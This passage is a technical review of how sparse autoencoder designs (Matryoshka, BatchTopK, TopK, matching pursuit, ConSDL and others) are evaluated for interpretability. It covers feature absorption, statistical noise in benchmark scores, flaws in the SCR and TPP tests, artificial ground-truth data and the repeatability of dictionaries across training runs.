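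Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other tests. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing (a ReLU design whose sparsity penalty changes during training) and ReLU. But P-annealing did better than Gated on absorption, and ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200 scored highest on single-feature probing. Matryoshka, which ranked only fifth on reconstruction, was the clearest example of this mismatch.

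### Absorption and nested dictionaries

Feature absorption happens when one concept implies another. Suppose the activation for most mammals is (1, 0), and the activation for a pig is (1, 1), the sum of a "mammal" direction and a "pig" direction. A dictionary with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs the pig activation exactly, using both features. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it exactly, but needs only the second feature, with a coefficient of 1.41. The L1 penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ, and a TopK autoencoder can use one more feature elsewhere in the reconstruction. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "mammal" feature is active for every mammal except pigs.

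Reconstruction error cannot detect this, because both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. The gaps can also be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with "s" that might activate on 95% of such words, with other features absorbing the remaining 5%. Anyone using that feature as a detector would have no simple rule for when it fails.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced, discourage absorption by nesting smaller dictionaries inside the full one. In a version with 4,096 features, the first 128 form the smallest dictionary, the first 512 the next and the first 2,048 the third. Training minimises the sum of four errors,

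‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₄₀₉₆‖²

where each x̂ uses only the active features in that part of the list. In the pig example, suppose that "mammal" comes first and is the only feature in the smallest dictionary. If it is inactive on pigs, that dictionary reconstructs (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it is active with a coefficient of 1, the error is 1. The extra term thus rewards keeping the general feature active even when a specific one is available.

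A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs activations less accurately from its full dictionary, because the early features have to serve all four reconstructions at once. It also takes more computation to train. In *Beyond SAEs*, with three training runs per setting, a Matryoshka autoencoder with 12,288 features needed about 17% more operations per activation than BatchTopK during training, but the same number for encoding afterward.

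For Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 features and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka's advantage grew with dictionary width. In wider dictionaries, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. All the autoencoders trained on the same amount of data, so the wider ones used more compute, yet most designs did worse on these two tests as width increased.

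Matryoshka's advantage depends on the setting. At L0 values above 200, it was often no better than the others, and its lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. Matryoshka also had no lead on small models in the probing results in *Beyond SAEs*. With 12,288 features and an L0 of about 128, it scored within 0.01 of TopK and BatchTopK on Pythia-160M and GPT-2. On CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, its one-feature score was 0.42, against 0.46 for TopK and 0.45 for BatchTopK.

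### How large a gain has to be

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited five of the eight tests, along with a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin, who also co-wrote *SAEBench*, checked whether repeated evaluations agree, whether scores rise as an autoencoder trains, and whether they track the ground truth on artificial data. The audit used reconstruction only as a reference. It left out absorption, which diagnoses one fault, and unlearning, which requires chat models.

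To measure the noise, Chanin evaluated one public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two autoencoders tested once each has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. To pass a 95% test, the difference has to exceed 2.78 times that, or about 3.93 × *s*. The multiplier is this large because *s* is estimated from only five runs. The table applies this threshold. For SCR and TPP, it uses the results for deleting 20 features, the number Karvonen and colleagues focus on.

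| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference | As a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | 0.6% |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 | 1% |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Probing, five datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 5% |
| SCR, deleting 20 features | 0.263 | 0.03 | 12% |
| TPP, deleting 20 features | 0.045 | 0.06 | 140% |

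If a new design scores 0.805 on the 113-dataset version of probing and the old one scores 0.800, one evaluation of each cannot show which is better, but it could if the new design scored 0.809. On TPP, the new design would have to more than double the old one's score to show that it is better. Matryoshka's margin on SCR is well above the noise, so any problem with that result would lie in what the test measures.

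In one-feature probing, the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.029 higher than the Frozen Decoder. If the same noise applies to these experiments with frozen dictionaries, a single evaluation of each could not establish that difference. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs of each, which makes the comparison more reliable.

These thresholds are minimums because they cover only repeated tests of one finished autoencoder, and a new training run changes the autoencoder too. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants three times each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. For one-feature probing on five datasets, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, the choice of variant for 5%, and changes during training for the rest.

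Only seven of the 34 scores clearly depended on the variant. Four described reconstruction or the share of live features, two came from the 113-dataset version of probing, and one was RAVEL's combined score. The ranking of the variants also changed from test to test. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.08 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.44 for four autoencoders that differed more widely.

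Squared error ranked the four variants in the same order in every run, so they did differ in reconstruction, but they may be equally good at everything else. The other tests may therefore be correct in finding no difference, rather than too insensitive to detect one. A researcher choosing between such variants would still get a winner from each test, but often a different one after retraining.

Squared error is the most precise measure available, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it does not predict the other measures well. Among the four more varied autoencoders, the spread in squared error was 14 times its fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The same ratio was 5 to 7 for the 113-dataset version of probing and 1.8 for automatic descriptions.

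### Two tests that fail

Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP, partly because their scores fell during training while other measures improved. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points. Reconstruction, probing, automatic descriptions and RAVEL's combined score improved steadily. TPP scores fell for all four autoencoders when the test deleted 50 or more features. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders even when the test deleted only ten. For one of them, the score fell by about 0.09 over the run, three times the smallest reliable difference.

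A decline isn't conclusive on its own, because training might split or absorb features and make it harder to isolate a concept by deleting a fixed number of them. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features are known, so that the quality of each autoencoder would be known too.

On this data, TPP scores for deleting ten features had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how closely the dictionary matched the true features. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 when deleting ten features but −0.64 when deleting 500, so better dictionaries tended to score worse with 500 deletions. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true features, and even with ten deletions it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

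The case against SCR is weaker when it deletes few features. Its correlation is then 0.65, similar to probing's, which ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 depending on the concept and the number of features. Chanin found that SCR's correlation dropped to −0.10 when features were active more often, but that figure comes from only five autoencoders. TPP has little in its favour at any setting. Matryoshka still leads on RAVEL, probing and absorption without these two tests, and it was built to reduce absorption.

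Another of Chanin's checks confirms that some tests do not measure the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working autoencoder, so that each feature was active on the same inputs but pointed in another feature's direction. The probing score on three datasets fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for automatic descriptions did not change, but RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A design whose advantage is better directions would therefore gain nothing on probing or descriptions.

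### Artificial activations with known features

The artificial data in the audit comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Its generator has 16,384 features, each with a random direction in 768 dimensions, and an average activation combines about 34 of them. The most common feature has a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. Most features belong to one of 128 trees. A child can be active only when its parent is, and children of the same parent can't be active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Weak random correlations link features across the trees.

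They recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because a dictionary for a real language model is probably also too narrow. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so they ran each design five times at each L0. They measured explained variance and two kinds of agreement with the true features. One pairs each learned direction with a true direction and averages the cosine similarities. The other treats each learned feature as a detector of its closest true feature and calculates an F1 score.

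The results resemble those from language models. Matryoshka had the best scores on both kinds of agreement despite poor reconstruction, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal. The best F1 score was about 0.88. Classifiers trained directly on the activations with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the information was present and the autoencoders failed to separate it.

Matching pursuit autoencoders, which search for one feature at a time, explained the most variance but scored poorly on both kinds of agreement with the ground truth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of true features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, as expected of a harder problem, but matching pursuit explained more even as its agreement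 with the ground truth fell.

As with the frozen random dictionaries, a search can reduce the error by using directions unrelated to the activation, and this works better when there are more directions per dimension. By a rough calculation, 25 steps with 4,096 random directions remove about 19% of a vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 70% in 256. A one-step encoder has less opportunity to do this because it chooses all its features before subtracting any of them.

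The same pattern appears in some real models but not all. In the probing results from *Beyond SAEs*, matching pursuit had the lowest one-feature scores on Pythia-160M and GPT-2, 0.67 on both, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for BatchTopK. On CLIP, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.45 for BatchTopK, and with five features it had the best score of all seven designs. Better reconstruction may therefore reflect better features in one model and accidental overlaps in another.

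### What the artificial data assumes

SynthSAEBench assumes that every activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, as an ordinary autoencoder does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a strength, because a design that fails when its own assumption holds exactly is unlikely to work on a real model, where the assumption may be only roughly true. This argument works for dense dictionaries but not for designs built on a different assumption, such as the mixture of factor analysers. That design is built on the assumption that activations fall into separate regions, so it could fail on this benchmark and still suit a language model.

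The generator also places directions at random, whereas Li and colleagues found that features occurring together in Gemma 2 2B tend to lie near one another. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to choose these values without evidence from real models.

Such choices can decide whether an architecture looks nearly perfect or nearly useless. One is the number of true features, which the experimenter has to guess. *Beyond SAEs* describes artificial data with 768 dimensions, 60 active features per activation and no hierarchy. When there were 3,072 true features, all equally common, TopK dictionaries of the correct width had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with them. The similarity fell to 0.81 with 6,144 true features and to 0.23 with 9,216.

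Matryoshka's success may likewise depend on the feature hierarchy in SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues used independent features, and Matryoshka recovered less than a tenth of them and did no better than BatchTopK. But their data was also much more crowded. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the ranking of designs stayed the same with a deeper hierarchy. Removing only the hierarchy from SynthSAEBench would show how much of Matryoshka's lead comes from it.

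The audit also relies on these assumptions, because it evaluated SCR and TPP partly by how well they agreed with the ground truth on this data. Its evidence from training on Gemma does not depend on them.

### Training the same design twice

Even when the true features are unknown, researchers can check whether two training runs of the same design find the same dictionary. The usual method pairs the features of the two dictionaries one to one so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then reports the average. This score is above zero even for random dictionaries, because each feature has thousands of possible partners. Among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.14.

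*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares every such score with its value for random dictionaries. With limited compute, the reconstruction error could level off while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training increased the agreement between feature directions, but agreement on when the features activate and on their effects lagged behind. A flat error curve is therefore no evidence that the features would reappear in another run. This is especially concerning for experiments with little data, such as the Expander study, which used 200,000 activations.

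In October 2026, *Beyond SAEs* compared the repeatability of seven designs. The first column of figures below is for CLIP autoencoders with 12,288 features and an L0 of about 128, with three runs of each design. Each run trained on about 250 million activations, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the differences. The next two columns are averages over two vision models and two language models at several widths and L0 values. Usable features are neither dead nor near-copies of others. The last column gives the compute used to train the CLIP autoencoders.

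| Design | Agreement between runs, CLIP | Agreement between runs, four models | Usable features, four models | Operations per activation in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.53 | 100% | 132 million |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.68 | 100% | 113 million |
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.74 | 94% | 113 million |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.73 | 99% | 113 million |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.77 | 98% | 113 million |
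| Matching pursuit | 0.69 | 0.82 | 76% | 1,151 million |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.84 | 100% | 1,349 million |

iSAE is a variant of TopK designed for repeatability. ConSDL is the method that the paper proposes. It replaces the encoder with the FISTA search, corrects the coefficients for shrinkage, and penalises features that are active together and point in similar directions.

The designs have equal width and nearly equal L0, but ConSDL uses about twelve times as much training compute as TopK. Longer training can itself make dictionaries more repeatable, and the comparison does not include a TopK autoencoder trained for twelve times as long. The tuning may also have favoured ConSDL. For ConSDL and ReLU, the researchers chose the sparsity penalty that gave the best combination of agreement and usable features, whereas for TopK they set *k* to the target L0. iSAE did not have ConSDL's compute advantage,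 so its lead over TopK on CLIP is easier to attribute to its design.

Duplicate features can inflate agreement between runs. Without the penalty on similar features, ConSDL's agreement on CLIP rose to 0.85, but about 5,600 of its 12,288 features were near-copies. Removing the copies lowered agreement to 0.78, the same as with the penalty. Matching pursuit's high score should also be read with caution, since only 76% of its features were usable. Its runs also used matched features less consistently, with an average correlation of 0.49 between their coefficients, compared with 0.69 for TopK.

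The most accurate design is not necessarily the most repeatable. In the earlier comparison on Pythia-160M, BatchTopK explained more of the variance than ReLU, but the ReLU dictionaries agreed better across runs. BatchTopK might be a reasonable choice for replacing an activation with its reconstruction, but repeatability matters more to someone publishing a list of a model's features, because another run could produce a different list.

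A design could make the same mistake in every run, so agreement between runs does not prove that its features are correct. Across the artificial datasets in *Beyond SAEs*, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true features. Matryoshka does not fit this pattern. It came closest to the true features in SynthSAEBench, but its runs agreed least on all four real models. The correlation comes from data without a hierarchy, so it may not hold for a design that depends on one. Or the general features in the smallest nested dictionary may recur across runs, with the low average coming from the thousands of specific features added in the larger ones. Measuring agreement separately for each nested dictionary would test this second explanation.
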